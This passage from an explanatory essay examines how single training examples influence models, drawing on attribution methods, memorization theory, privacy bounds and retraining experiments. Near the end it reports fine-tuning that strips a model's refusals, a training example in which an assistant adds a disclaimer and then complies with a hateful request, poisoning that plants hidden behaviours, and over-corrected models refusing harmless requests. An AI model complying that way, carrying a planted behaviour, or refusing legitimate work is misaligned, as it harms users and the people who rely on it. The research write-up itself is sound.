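Either the estimates are wrong in such cases, or the example did influence the model in a way that does not show in the text. The table shows that at least some estimates are wrong. For about 70 percent of the queries, the two methods rank different examples first for the same model and the same query, so at least one of them has missed the most influential example. These errors may be small, since with so many training examples there may be near ties at the top. But near ties can hardly explain why one method's rate of irrelevant examples is more than twice the other's.

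*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* gives stronger evidence of estimation error. Its experiments fine-tune a language model on invented facts, so that the only possible sources are known. In one case, a standard method ranked a document that taught the fact 1,499th out of 1,500. This happened because these methods use gradients, and with the usual loss, a word that the model predicts with probability p contributes a gradient proportional to 1 − p. Once the model has learned a fact well, the words that taught it contribute almost nothing, and averaging over the whole document dilutes them further. Removing the factor 1 − p moved the document up to 12th place. In a separate test on real facts, deleting one method's top-ranked documents and retraining reduced accuracy on those facts by 40 percent with this change, compared with 8 percent without it. The change also produced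 larger drops for the other two methods.

However, hidden influence is less likely with these invented facts than with ordinary training data. A made-up function name has no namesakes and no typical answers, so general associations like the one that linked Alemayehu to Addis Ababa can have little effect.

Li, Le and colleagues offer some evidence for hidden influence. A method that only compares the model's internal representations of two texts found more relevant examples than LoGRA (an average rating of 2.83 against 2.49), but one extra training step on its choices had only about a quarter of the effect of a step on LoGRA's. They also describe a training example that both LoRIF and LoGRA ranked first for many queries. In it, a user asks for a hateful monologue under the pretext of fiction, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies. The queries were about other sensitive subjects,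 such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse or a case of legal negligence. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. This is plausible, but they went looking for such a case and don't report retraining the model without the example. An example that ranks first for many unrelated queries may also just have an unusually large gradient, a known source of false proponents that Chang and colleagues correct for.

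Estimation error probably explains much of the irrelevance in the judge's ratings, since changing only the method reduces it sharply. It is unknown how much of the remaining 16 to 18 percent is real influence. The judge rated only shortened text, and even the full text would not show whether an example influenced the model.

### Removing the top and the bottom of a ranking

Retraining without the examples is a more direct test of whether they are proponents or opponents. Li, Le and colleagues did this with GPT2-small, an older language model with 124 million parameters, and 232,585 blocks of text from Wikipedia. They chose ten test passages and ranked all the blocks separately for each. They then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked blocks, retrained the model with three seeds, and measured its perplexity on the test passage. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A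 model with a perplexity of 20 is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. The table shows how much perplexity changed, compared with training on all the data, when blocks were removed according to LoRIF's rankings.

| Blocks removed | From the top | From the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
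| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

In every case, as expected, removing the estimated proponents made the model worse and removing the estimated opponents made it better. But removing the top 128 blocks, about one in 1,800, had nearly twelve times the effect of removing the bottom 128. This may be because an encyclopedia contains a few passages closely related to any given text but little that seriously hurts the model's performance on it. Another possible reason is that the method is worse at identifying opponents than proponents.

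The experiment uses only ten test passages, and the number of training steps differs between the runs. The model makes three passes over the data in batches of eight, so removing data reduces the number of steps. Removing 128 blocks cuts 48 of about 87,000 steps, which hardly matters, but removing a quarter of the data cuts nearly 22,000. Shorter training would normally raise perplexity, which may exaggerate the harm from removing proponents and hide some of the gain from removing opponents. The test also removes blocks in groups, so it does not measure how much any one of the 128 contributed.

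## Why one example can change a trained model

Training computes a model from its data, so a change in the data can change the model, but it doesn't have to. The median of a thousand incomes, for example, hardly moves when one person is removed. For a single example to change a prediction, something must make its effect large enough to notice. The example may lie far from the rest of the data or be the only one of its kind, the prediction may have been nearly tied, or training may have enlarged a small early difference.

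### Leverage and residual

The exact least-squares formula for leaving out one example, used earlier to check the outlier's effect, takes only a few steps to derive. On the line through the origin, the fitted slope satisfies θ · Σx² = Σxy. Leaving out the example (x, y) takes its terms out of both sums, so the new slope satisfies

θ_−i (Σx² − x²) = Σxy − xy

Let r = y − θx be the example's residual, its error under the full fit. Substituting θΣx² for Σxy and θx + r for y turns the right-hand side into θ(Σx² − x²) − xr. Dividing by Σx² − x² and rearranging gives

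θ − θ_−i = x r / (Σx² (1 − h)),  with h = x² / Σx²

The number h is the example's leverage. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, proves the general version for any number of inputs. Leverage depends only on the inputs, and for this line the leverages of all the examples add up to 1. The three good examples have leverages of 0.026, 0.103 and 0.231, and the outlier at (5, 1.2) has a leverage of 0.641. With a residual of −3.159, the outlier shifts the slope by −1.128, as before.

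The same formula can be written as a weighted average:

θ = (1 − h) · θ_−i + h · (y/x)

An example's leverage is the weight that its own slope, y/x, has in the fitted slope. An example therefore changes the fit only if it has leverage and lies off the line fitted to the other examples. A point at (5, 10) would have the same leverage of 0.641 but would not change the slope, because it lies on the line y = 2x. A point at (0.1, −8.6) would miss that line by 8.8, as the outlier does, but with a leverage of 0.0007 it would shift the slope by only 0.063.

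Residuals alone are a poor guide to which example is responsible. The largest residual in the full fit, 3.385, belongs to (3, 6), a good example. The outlier's residual, −3.159, is smaller in size because the outlier has pulled the line towards itself. Dividing it by 1 − h, which is 0.359, corrects for this pull and gives −8.8, the outlier's residual from the line fitted to the other three examples.

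The outlier can move the slope by any amount. If its target is y instead of 1.2, the slope is (28 + 5y) / 39, so a target of −1,000 makes it about −127. Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that must be corrupted to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Hammoudeh and Lowd give it as 0 for least squares, since one bad example is enough however large the dataset. They contrast least squares with a method by the statistician Peter Rousseeuw, which minimises the median of the squared errors instead of their mean and has a breakdown point of 50 percent, the highest possible. On the four examples, a slope of 2 gives squared errors of 0, 0, 0 and 77.44. Their median is 0, the minimum, and it stays 0 whatever the outlier's target is.

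The median-based fit would ignore the fourth example just as completely if it were an accurate record of something rare.

### The only example of its kind

Suppose a model of house prices has an input that is 1 for lighthouses and 0 for every other building, and the training data contains one lighthouse. The coefficient on that input affects no other prediction, so least squares sets it to whatever value makes the predicted price of the lighthouse exactly right. The lighthouse has a leverage of 1 and a residual of 0. Without the lighthouse, the data wouldn't determine the coefficient. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that if s examples have identical inputs, none of them has a leverage above 1/s. Adding a second lighthouse with identical inputs would halve the first one's leverage, but adding a million ordinary houses would leave it at 1. The four children among Koh and Liang's 20,000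 diabetic patients were close to this situation.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* builds a theory on such cases. It treats each class in a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Any sample of n examples will then contain many subpopulations exactly once. Some of these make up around 1/n of all data, so they are likely to appear again, and learning the label of the single example improves accuracy. Others are so rare that learning the label is useless. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, so the learning algorithm has to memorize both or lose accuracy on the more frequent kind.

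The theory puts a number on that loss. If α is a subpopulation's share of all data, then

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of one-off examples not fitted)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

The chance that a subpopulation with share α of the data appears exactly once among n training examples is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ is the average share of a subpopulation that appears once. The paper's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. In this example, τ is about 0.47/n, about five times the share of the rarest subpopulation. About 17 percent of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum.

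The result assumes that the model cannot work out the label of a one-off example from the rest of the data, and that learning that label carries over to new members of the same subpopulation. The theory also covers wrong labels. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled relatives, the algorithm can infer the right label from them, so memorizing the wrong one has no benefit. The wrong label is the best information available only when the example has no such relatives.

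In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for this effect by comparing thousands of image classifiers trained on random parts of the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found 1,462 test images for which a memorized training image of the same class raised the probability of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of these, only one training image did so, and the paired images usually looked alike. This is good evidence that a single training image can be the sole support for a correct answer, but the 1,462 images were only 2.9 percent of the test set. The total benefit of memorization was also modest. Removing the 32 percent of training images with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

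Later work has extended and qualified the account. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorizing errors can make a model worse when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

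### Predictions near a boundary

A classifier's label can change even when the parameters barely change. Suppose someone uses the line to label inputs "high" when the prediction is above 3.4 and "low" otherwise. At x = 4 the full model predicts 3.487, which is "high". Without (1, 2), the example with the least leverage, the prediction drops to 3.368 and the label becomes "low". Removing either of the other good examples also changes the label to "low". Removing the outlier, which has the largest influence on the loss at (4, 8), raises the prediction to 8 and leaves the label unchanged.

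A classifier usually gives each class a score and picks the highest. The gap between the two highest scores is the margin. Removing a training example flips the label if it lowers the top score relative to the second-highest by more than the margin. In such a case the test point is unusual, but the training example may be quite ordinary.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no conclusions in statistics. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) reanalysed a randomized trial of small loans in Bosnia with about 1,200 households. The estimated effect on profit was 37.5 with a standard error of 19.8, a ratio of 1.90, just below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Dropping one well-chosen household changed the estimate to 43.7 and the standard error to 18.9, a ratio of 2.32. This made the result significant, although the estimate moved by less than a third of its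 standard error. Making the estimate negative required dropping 14 households.

A language model often has several plausible candidates for the next token. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that microscopic changes in a model's internal representations matter most when the top two candidates are almost tied. The experiment disturbed a trained model rather than its training data, but a small change from either source can flip a near tie. If the model always picks the top candidate, a flip changes both that token and the text on which all later tokens depend.

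### Many solutions and growing differences

The line has a single best slope, but the two-pixel model from the previous section has many equally good solutions. Any two weights that add up to 1 perfectly fit its one training image, in which both pixels are dark. Gradient descent ended at 0.5 and 0.5 because it started from zero. If it starts from 1 and 0, it stays there. These two solutions give different outputs for an image with only one dark pixel. Large networks have far more freedom in which weights fit their training data, so the solution they reach depends on the path of training.

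Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for how one example's effect travels along that path. Let d_t be the rate at which the parameters after step t change as the weight of example z_k is reduced. Then

d_(t+1) = (I − η H_t) d_t + (η / |B|) ∇L(z_k; θ_t)

The last term appears only in steps whose batch contains z_k. H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch's average loss, which describes the loss's curvature, and I is the identity matrix. With a single parameter, the bracket is 1 − η × curvature. In a valley of the loss, the curvature is positive and, with a small learning rate, the bracket is between 0 and 1, so each step shrinks the difference from earlier steps. On a ridge, the curvature is negative and the bracket is above 1, so the difference grows.

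A single example can change the result of training even in a model with one parameter, θ, and the loss (θ² − 1)² / 4. This loss has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0, where the curvature is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, small differences between runs near 0 grow by a factor of about 1.1 per step. A run that starts at 0.001 ends up at 1 and one that starts at −0.001 ends up at −1, both within about a hundred steps. If one example's gradient pushes θ across 0 in the first step, the run ends at the other minimum, even if training never uses that example again.

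Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured this growth in real networks. They made two copies of a network, slightly altered the weights of one, and trained both on the same batches with the same random choices. They computed the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A high barrier means that the copies ended in different valleys. For a small image classifier, altering a single weight at the start of training produced a high barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5 percent of the way through training, and by the halfway point only very large ones, a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, affected the barrier at all.

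How fast the differences grow seems to depend on the setting. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) found exponential growth in a small network for about 30 passes over the data.

Language models can be sensitive to tiny changes in their weights well after training begins. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps and disturbed its weights by a nominal 10⁻⁵ at various points. When they disturbed it at step 2,000 and trained it for 200 more steps on the same batches as an undisturbed run, its top choice of next token differed from that run's in 35.7 percent of cases, with almost no change in validation loss. By then, the two runs' weight updates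 differed by 96 percent of their size, compared with 4 percent after the same disturbance at step 4,000. Much of this contrast may come from the learning rate, which was closely correlated (0.98) with how far apart the updates ended up. Most of the changed choices were near ties, so predictions changed both because training enlarged the difference between the runs and because the margins were narrow. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, similar disturbances changed only about 2.3 percent of top choices.

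These experiments disturbed the weights directly, whereas Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, changed the data. They trained pairs of small language models that were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one model in each pair received a different text in one of the batch's 256 rows. In one version, the distance between the two sets of weights was 1.4 after 50 more steps, 220 around the middle of training and 237 at the end. Across all versions, the final distance averaged 44 percent of the distance between models with different seeds, but the loss barrier was only 3 percent as high. The paired models had therefore moved far apart within nearly the same valley. This fits the rapid fading that Kwok and colleagues saw, since step 200 is 2 percent of the way through training.

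The content of the new row made almost no difference to how far the weights moved, with random keyboard characters moving them as far as fluent prose, to within 2 percent. The models did learn the prose passages. Fifty steps later, they predicted them measurably better than models that had received another text, but Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage by the end of training. Path dependence can therefore give an example a lasting effect that has little to do with its content. Another example in its place might have moved the model just as far, perhaps in a different direction.

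### Dilution

One argument that a single example should matter little in practice is that training minimises an average over n examples, so each has a weight of only 1/n. If each of the three good examples appears 100 times, the outlier is one of 301. Its leverage falls from 0.641 to 25 / 1,425, or 0.018, and it shifts the slope by 0.031 instead of 1.128. The loss at (4, 8) falls from 20.37 to 0.015.

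The argument holds well beyond lines. Suppose that no example's gradient is ever larger than G, and that the average loss has a curvature of at least c in every direction. At θ_−i the gradients of all the other examples cancel out, so the gradient of the full average is that of the left-out example divided by n, which is at most G/n. With a curvature of at least c, a point where the gradient is that small must lie close to the minimum:

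|θ − θ_−i| ≤ G / (c n)

In the line example, with half the squared error as the loss, the outlier's gradient at slope 2 is 5 × 8.8 = 44, and c n is Σx². The bound is therefore 44/39 = 1.128 for the small dataset and 44/1,425 = 0.031 for the large one, which exactly match the shifts above.

An extreme outlier violates the assumption about G, because the gradient of the squared error has no upper limit. Among 301 examples, one with a target of about −312 instead of 1.2 would again shift the slope by the full 1.128.

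The assumption about c fails for the lighthouse. Only one example contributes to the curvature along the lighthouse coefficient, so when averaged over n examples, that curvature is proportional to 1/n. This cancels the n in the bound, so adding other kinds of data does not dilute the example's influence.

Even if both assumptions hold and the parameters move as little as the bound requires, the model's predicted label for an input near a decision boundary can still change. Labels are discrete, so a small change in the parameters can be enough to switch one.

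Path dependence undermines the argument because the bound compares two minima and assumes that each is the only one for its dataset. A network's loss has many minima, and the bound does not limit how far apart two of them can be.

For most pairs of a training example and a test point, the example is not an extreme outlier or the only one supporting the prediction, and the prediction is not a near tie. This helps explain why removing one example from a large dataset usually changes the model's predictions so little, even though two training runs can end with quite different weights.

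### Stability and differential privacy

Some learning algorithms guarantee a limit on how much one example can matter. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing any one example, in any dataset of a given size, changes the expected loss at any test point by at most β, where the expectation is over the algorithm's random choices. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) proves that gradient descent on random batches is uniformly stable under certain conditions. When the losses have a minimum curvature, like c above, it stays stable however long training runs. The paper is mainly about performance on new data. If no single example matters much, the model can't do much better on its training examples than on others.

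Uniform stability describes the worst case. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that it ignores where the data comes from, so the real effect on ordinary data may be far below β. It also limits only the average over runs, so two particular runs can differ by more than β, for example if a small difference grows during training.

Differential privacy is stricter, because it limits the probability of every possible outcome. A randomized training procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

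P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is the constant 2.718. With ε = 0 the two datasets lead to exactly the same probabilities, and with ε = 0.1 no probability can differ by more than a factor of 1.105. The set S can be all the models that give a certain answer on a certain test point, so the definition covers every prediction. If p and q are the probabilities of that answer with and without the example, then p ≤ e^ε q and 1 − q ≤ e^ε (1 − p). Together these give

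p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

The ceiling is 5 percentage points for ε = 0.1 and 46 for ε = 1, just below the example threshold of 50 points (0.5) in the earlier definition of memorization. For ε = 5 it is almost 99, which hardly restricts a single prediction. A common way to train a network privately is to cap the size of each example's gradient and add random noise to every update. The cap provides the bound G on gradient size that squared error lacks, and the noise hides what remains of the example's contribution.

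The protection lowers accuracy. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* cites results from 2017 in which private training reached 98 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2 percent for the same model without privacy, and 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8 percent. The long-tail theory predicts a loss of this kind. A model that can't memorize the label of a one-off example is less accurate on the rest of that example's subpopulation, so accuracy drops most for the groups with the least data.

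## Experiments that remove or add a single example

Most networks in use have no guarantee of stability or privacy, so only experiments can show how much one example matters to them. The direct method is leave-one-out retraining. Black and Fredrikson (2021) used it on five datasets in *Leave-one-out Unfairness* to study fairness. A bank's model might approve a car loan only because an unrelated person's earlier application to the same bank was in the training data. They argue that such a decision is arbitrary, and that people may reasonably call it unfair even if the model is accurate overall.

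### Leave-one-out unfairness

For a person with features x, a training set S and a learning procedure h, Black and Fredrikson define leave-one-out unfairness (LUF) as

LUF(h, S, x) = max over i and k of | P[h_S(x) = k] − P[h_S∖i(x) = k] |

Here h_S is the model trained on S, h_S∖i is the model trained without example i, and k is one of the possible predictions. The probabilities are over the random choices in training. LUF is the largest change that removing any one example can make to the probability of any prediction for x. Its average over the population is the expected LUF.

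The definition doesn't use the correct label, so a prediction that changes from wrong to right counts as much as the reverse. It also takes the worst case over training examples, because an average would hide the few people whose outcomes depend heavily on someone else's data.

LUF is stricter than leave-one-out stability, an older condition that limits the average size of an example's self-influence. Black and Fredrikson show the difference with three points and a made-up learning rule. Removing any point leaves the error on that point unchanged, so the rule has perfect leave-one-out stability. But each removal changes the prediction for one of the other points, and the expected LUF is 1, the maximum.

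Differential privacy is stricter still. Black and Fredrikson prove that a private procedure has an LUF of at most e^ε − 1 + δ, where δ is a small extra allowance in a common, looser version of the privacy definition. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 10.5 percentage points, about twice the ceiling derived in the previous section. A low LUF does not imply differential privacy. Suppose the data form two well-separated clusters, one per class, and the model labels each input by its nearest training example. If the training set has at least two examples from each cluster, no single removal changes a prediction inside either cluster, so LUF is zero for everyone. But removing an example can still move the boundary in the empty gap between the clusters, which violates differential privacy.

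### Removing one person at a time

Black and Fredrikson trained a network to judge whether two photographs show the same person, using about 13,000 pictures of 1,680 people. They removed 25 randomly chosen people in turn and retrained the network each time, holding the sources of randomness fixed. Twelve percent of the network's predictions changed, while its accuracy changed by less than 2 percent. In one case, the network matched two clearly different people with a confidence of 0.84. Removing a third person from the data and retraining lowered that confidence to 0.07.

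A second network used US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It predicted with a confidence of 0.87 that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than that. Black and Fredrikson then removed a 39-year-old man from the training data, and the retrained network made the opposite prediction about her. The man had left school after 11th grade, worked in the service industry, and had no obvious connection to the woman. Removing him changed 603 predictions in all, about 2 percent of the dataset.

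For the main experiment they added datasets of credit records, brain recordings of seizures and small pictures of clothing. On each dataset they trained 100 networks (50 for faces), each with a different example missing, and counted the inputs whose prediction changed in at least one of them. The paper's introduction gives the affected share as up to 7 percent, but the detailed results show about 7 percent for credit, 10 percent for the census data and 77 percent for faces. Each removal changed at least one other prediction.

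Part of the 77 percent came from the random choice of face pairs during that network's training, rather than from the removals. An appendix to *Leave-one-out Unfairness* repeats the test with a fixed set of pairs and 25 removals. The affected share was still about 69 percent, although this network was less accurate (76 percent, compared with 87 percent for the first).

On most datasets, many of the predictions that changed had a confidence above 0.9, but on the census data, changes became much rarer as confidence rose. Linear models' predictions changed far less often, except on faces, where the models performed very poorly. The linear model predictions that changed had nearly always been close to the decision boundary.

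More training data did not clearly reduce the effect of a single example. The clothing dataset has 60,000 training images and the credit dataset about 800 records, yet their affected shares were within one percentage point of each other. This comparison is a weak test because the tasks and networks also differ.

Black and Fredrikson found that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, roughly doubled the affected share in most cases and nearly tripled it on the credit data. The paper's introduction gives a larger figure, up to five times. They had expected that networks built to resist small changes in their inputs might also resist small changes in their training data. Randomized smoothing, which averages a trained network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input, changed the share by less than one percentage point on most datasets.

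### This person or any disturbance

The prediction for the woman changed when the 39-year-old man was removed and the seed stayed the same, so in a literal sense he affected it. But if removing almost anyone else, or changing only the seed, would have been as likely to change the prediction, the result has little to do with him.

For comparison, Black and Fredrikson trained each network with 100 different seeds on the same data and counted changed predictions by the same method. New seeds changed more predictions than removals did on the clothing and credit data, and fewer on the census and seizure data. Small changes to the architecture also altered a substantial share of predictions, but that comparison is rougher because it used only three architectures per dataset.

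If each removal in the census experiment had changed an independent, random 2 percent of predictions, 100 removals would have affected 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent, of the dataset. The actual share was about 10 percent. So if the man's removal was typical, different removals must have changed largely the same predictions.

Fixing the seed also changes what the experiment measures. Suppose a person's application succeeds under half of all seeds, with or without any given training example. That person's LUF is zero by definition. With one fixed seed, every probability in the formula becomes 0 or 1. If each removal disturbs training about as much as a new seed would, it has an even chance of reversing the decision. At least one of 100 removals will then almost certainly reverse it, which makes the measured LUF 1. Black and Fredrikson repeated their experiments with several seeds and found broadly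 similar rates, but the rates could be similar even if the same removal did not reverse the same prediction each time.

Some of the changed predictions may also have come from a change in the order of the training examples. Black and Fredrikson deleted each example from the training set, and Keras, the software they used, shuffles the data by default. Unless something kept the remaining examples in place, a deletion could have changed their order even with the same seed.

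To find the smallest disturbance that changes the outcome of training, Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one starting weight of a network by a single bit, the smallest amount the computer can represent, and trained it exactly as before. The table gives the share of test predictions on which two networks disagreed, both for pairs that differed only in such a bit and for pairs in which every source of randomness varied.

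| Task | One bit changed | All randomness varied |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Next word in news text | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.30% | 0.56% |

For the small photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy across one-bit runs was only 0.21 percentage points. Black and Fredrikson saw the same pattern with faces, where many individual predictions changed but overall accuracy hardly did. In linear models, changing a bit altered no predictions.

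Removing a training example alters at least one weight update, normally by far more than one bit. Summers and Dinneen point out that anything that affects the weights at all will produce at least as much variation as a one-bit change. Removing any single image from the training set of a network like their photograph classifier would therefore probably change about a tenth of the network's predictions. This explains most of what Black and Fredrikson observed without reference to the removed person's age, job or face. Similarly, in Speck and Shepard's language models, a row of random characters moved the weights as far as a row of prose.

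None of this answers the complaint about fairness, because an applicant whose loan depends on a rounding error has as much reason to object as one whose loan depends on whether a stranger's data was in the training set. But the results do suggest that combining several networks would partly help. Summers and Dinneen found that two single networks disagreed on 10.7 percent of the small photographs, while two groups of ten networks, with predictions averaged within each group, disagreed on 2.9 percent.

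### Later tests with many seeds

Crediting a particular example requires showing that removing it has a consistent effect across seeds. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested this for every pair of a training image and a test image in two small datasets, one with 150 training images of handwritten digits and the other with 500 small photographs. They trained ten networks on the full dataset and ten with each image removed by setting its weight in the loss to zero. Using the last five saved versions of each network, they tested whether the average change in loss differed from zero.

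Such a test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an average change at least that large if the true effect were zero. If no removal had any real effect, the p-values from a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5.

| Source of randomness | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Same start, different batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

For the photographs, the typical effect of one image was indistinguishable from noise, even with only 500 images in the training set. For the digits, removing an image had a clear effect when all the networks started from the same parameters, but a much less clear one when they did not. Nguyen and colleagues found that pairs with a consistent effect were rare, and they recommend trusting influence scores only for such pairs.

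Mlodozeniec and colleagues reached a compatible result with a small network that predicts a property of concrete. Removing one example had a real effect, but they could see it only by averaging over a very large number of seeds.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compares how much medical risk predictions vary when models are retrained on resampled data and when only the random seed changes. It does not test the removal of single patients. For one simulated patient with a true risk of 0.381, 100 neural networks trained on the same 500 records with different seeds gave different risk estimates. In both kinds of test, predictions varied more for neural networks than for logistic regression, a simple linear method. Treatment decisions changed mainly for patients near the treatment threshold.

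### One refusal after harmful fine-tuning

If an example's content matters, training on it should push a model in a predictable direction. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in language models in *Safety at One Shot*, by adding an example instead of removing one.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but customers can often train these models further on their own data, and this fine-tuning can undo the refusals. Zhang and colleagues first undid the refusals of several models this way, for instance by fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They then fine-tuned each of these models ten times on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines.

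They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To measure refusal, they sent each model harmful requests from standard test sets that did not overlap with the training examples, and a separate classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model failed to refuse. GPT-4 also scored the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. The table shows attack success rates for three of the models.

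| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The single example also restored safety when the harmful data contained the same question with a compliant answer, and after fine-tuning on as many as 1,000 harmful examples. The models kept the skills they had learned from ordinary fine-tuning data. A Llama model trained on database queries mixed with harmful examples scored 97.3 before training on the refusal and 97.1 after. GPT-4.1, which had lost less of its safety, also recovered fully, but OpenAI's service requires at least ten examples, so that result does not show the effect of a single example.

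Random disturbance cannot plausibly explain these results, because it would not lower the rate in every model after every kind of harmful training. Models that start from pretrained weights are also less sensitive to small disturbances. Kwok and colleagues found them orders of magnitude more stable than networks that start from random weights, although longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

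Training on a refusal mattered more than which refusal it was. Zhang and colleagues had used an algorithm to choose theirs from 256 candidates, looking for the best recovery of safety with the least harm to other skills. They also tried single refusals of other kinds on a Llama-2 model whose attack success rate was 95.2 percent. A refusal to help with illegal activity lowered the rate to 0.6 percent, and a refusal to write malware lowered it to 16.4 percent. Each of three refusals of very general requests lowered it to between 0 and 0.3 percent. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary question with an ordinary answer, which would show how much of the recovery comes from any brief extra training.

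Zhang and colleagues explain the effect through gradients. The gradient of one refusal is a large table of numbers for each layer, but a few directions account for most of it. In four models, the top 20 directions held between 86 and 95 percent of its energy (the sum of squares). These directions largely overlapped with those of the average gradient over all the candidate refusals and pointed almost opposite to the gradients of harmful examples. One refusal can therefore change the model much as the whole set would. The original safety training probably helps too. If harmful fine-tuning mostly suppressed the model's tendency to refuse without erasing it, one example could be enough to restore it.

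The models ended up refusing more harmful requests than they originally had, so they may also refuse too many harmless ones. Their scores on general knowledge and conversation hardly changed, but those tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. In a related experiment, the researchers added the refusal directions directly to the weights. When they made this correction too strong, the model began to reject harmless requests.

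### A short phase and a large corpus

The refusal had a large influence because it was the only example in its phase of training. Leaving it out would mean skipping the phase, and the attack success rate of the Llama model in the table would stay at 95.5 percent. Leaving the same example out of a large collection of refusals would probably change very little, since the others have a similar effect on the model.

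The four-point line shows the size of this difference. The fitted slope is 0.872, and removing (1, 2) before training lowers it by only 0.030. Suppose instead that someone takes the finished line and trains it for ten more steps on (1, 2) alone, with a learning rate of 0.05. The gradient of this example is θ − 2, so each step closes 5 percent of the gap between the slope and 2:

θ_after = 2 − (2 − 0.872) × 0.95^10 = 1.325

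The slope rises by 0.453, about 15 times the effect of removing the same example. If every example in the original data appeared 100 times, removing one copy of (1, 2) would have roughly a hundredth of the effect, but the effect of the ten extra steps would not change.

In a large training run, an example shares its batch with many others and may appear only once. Later steps can also gradually weaken its effect, as happened in Speck and Shepard's models. In *Safety at One Shot*, the refusal made up every batch of its training phase, and no training came after it. The paper is therefore good evidence that one example can redirect a finished model, but it provides little evidence of how much a typical example in a large corpus affects the model.

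### Number and share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied examples planted in training data to teach a language model a hidden behaviour. Whether the model learned the behaviour depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and hardly on their share of the data. This is an important exception to the dilution argument, which predicts that an example matters less as the rest of the data grows.

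This contradicts the simple form of the argument, in which an example's effect falls in proportion to 1/n. It fits the lighthouse case, where ordinary houses did not affect the lighthouse's coefficient. Ordinary text may likewise have little effect on an unusual behaviour that only the planted examples teach. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset some of the dilution when model and dataset grow together.

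Dilution seems to occur for some text that appears only once. For *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models built for research on memorization, researchers inserted chosen passages into training corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the smaller corpus were better at memorizing a password that appeared only once, and models could forget inserted text that did not appear again later in training. Repetition may explain why planted data behaves differently, since planted examples reinforce one another and a single password is not reinforced in this way. Souly and colleagues studied sets of examples that teach the same thing, so their finding gives no reason to expect that one of those examples would have had a noticeable effect alone.

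## Influence when training is partly random

Two training runs on the same data usually give different models, so comparing one model trained with an example to one trained without it mixes the example's effect with chance. The earlier one-parameter model with the loss (θ² − 1)² / 4 shows how misleading this comparison can be. Training takes θ to 1 from a positive starting value and to −1 from a negative one. Suppose the starting value is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and one example's only effect on training is to raise that value by 0.01. Let the quality measure be the squared error (θ − 1)², which is 0 for a run that ends at 1 and 4 for a run that ends at −1.

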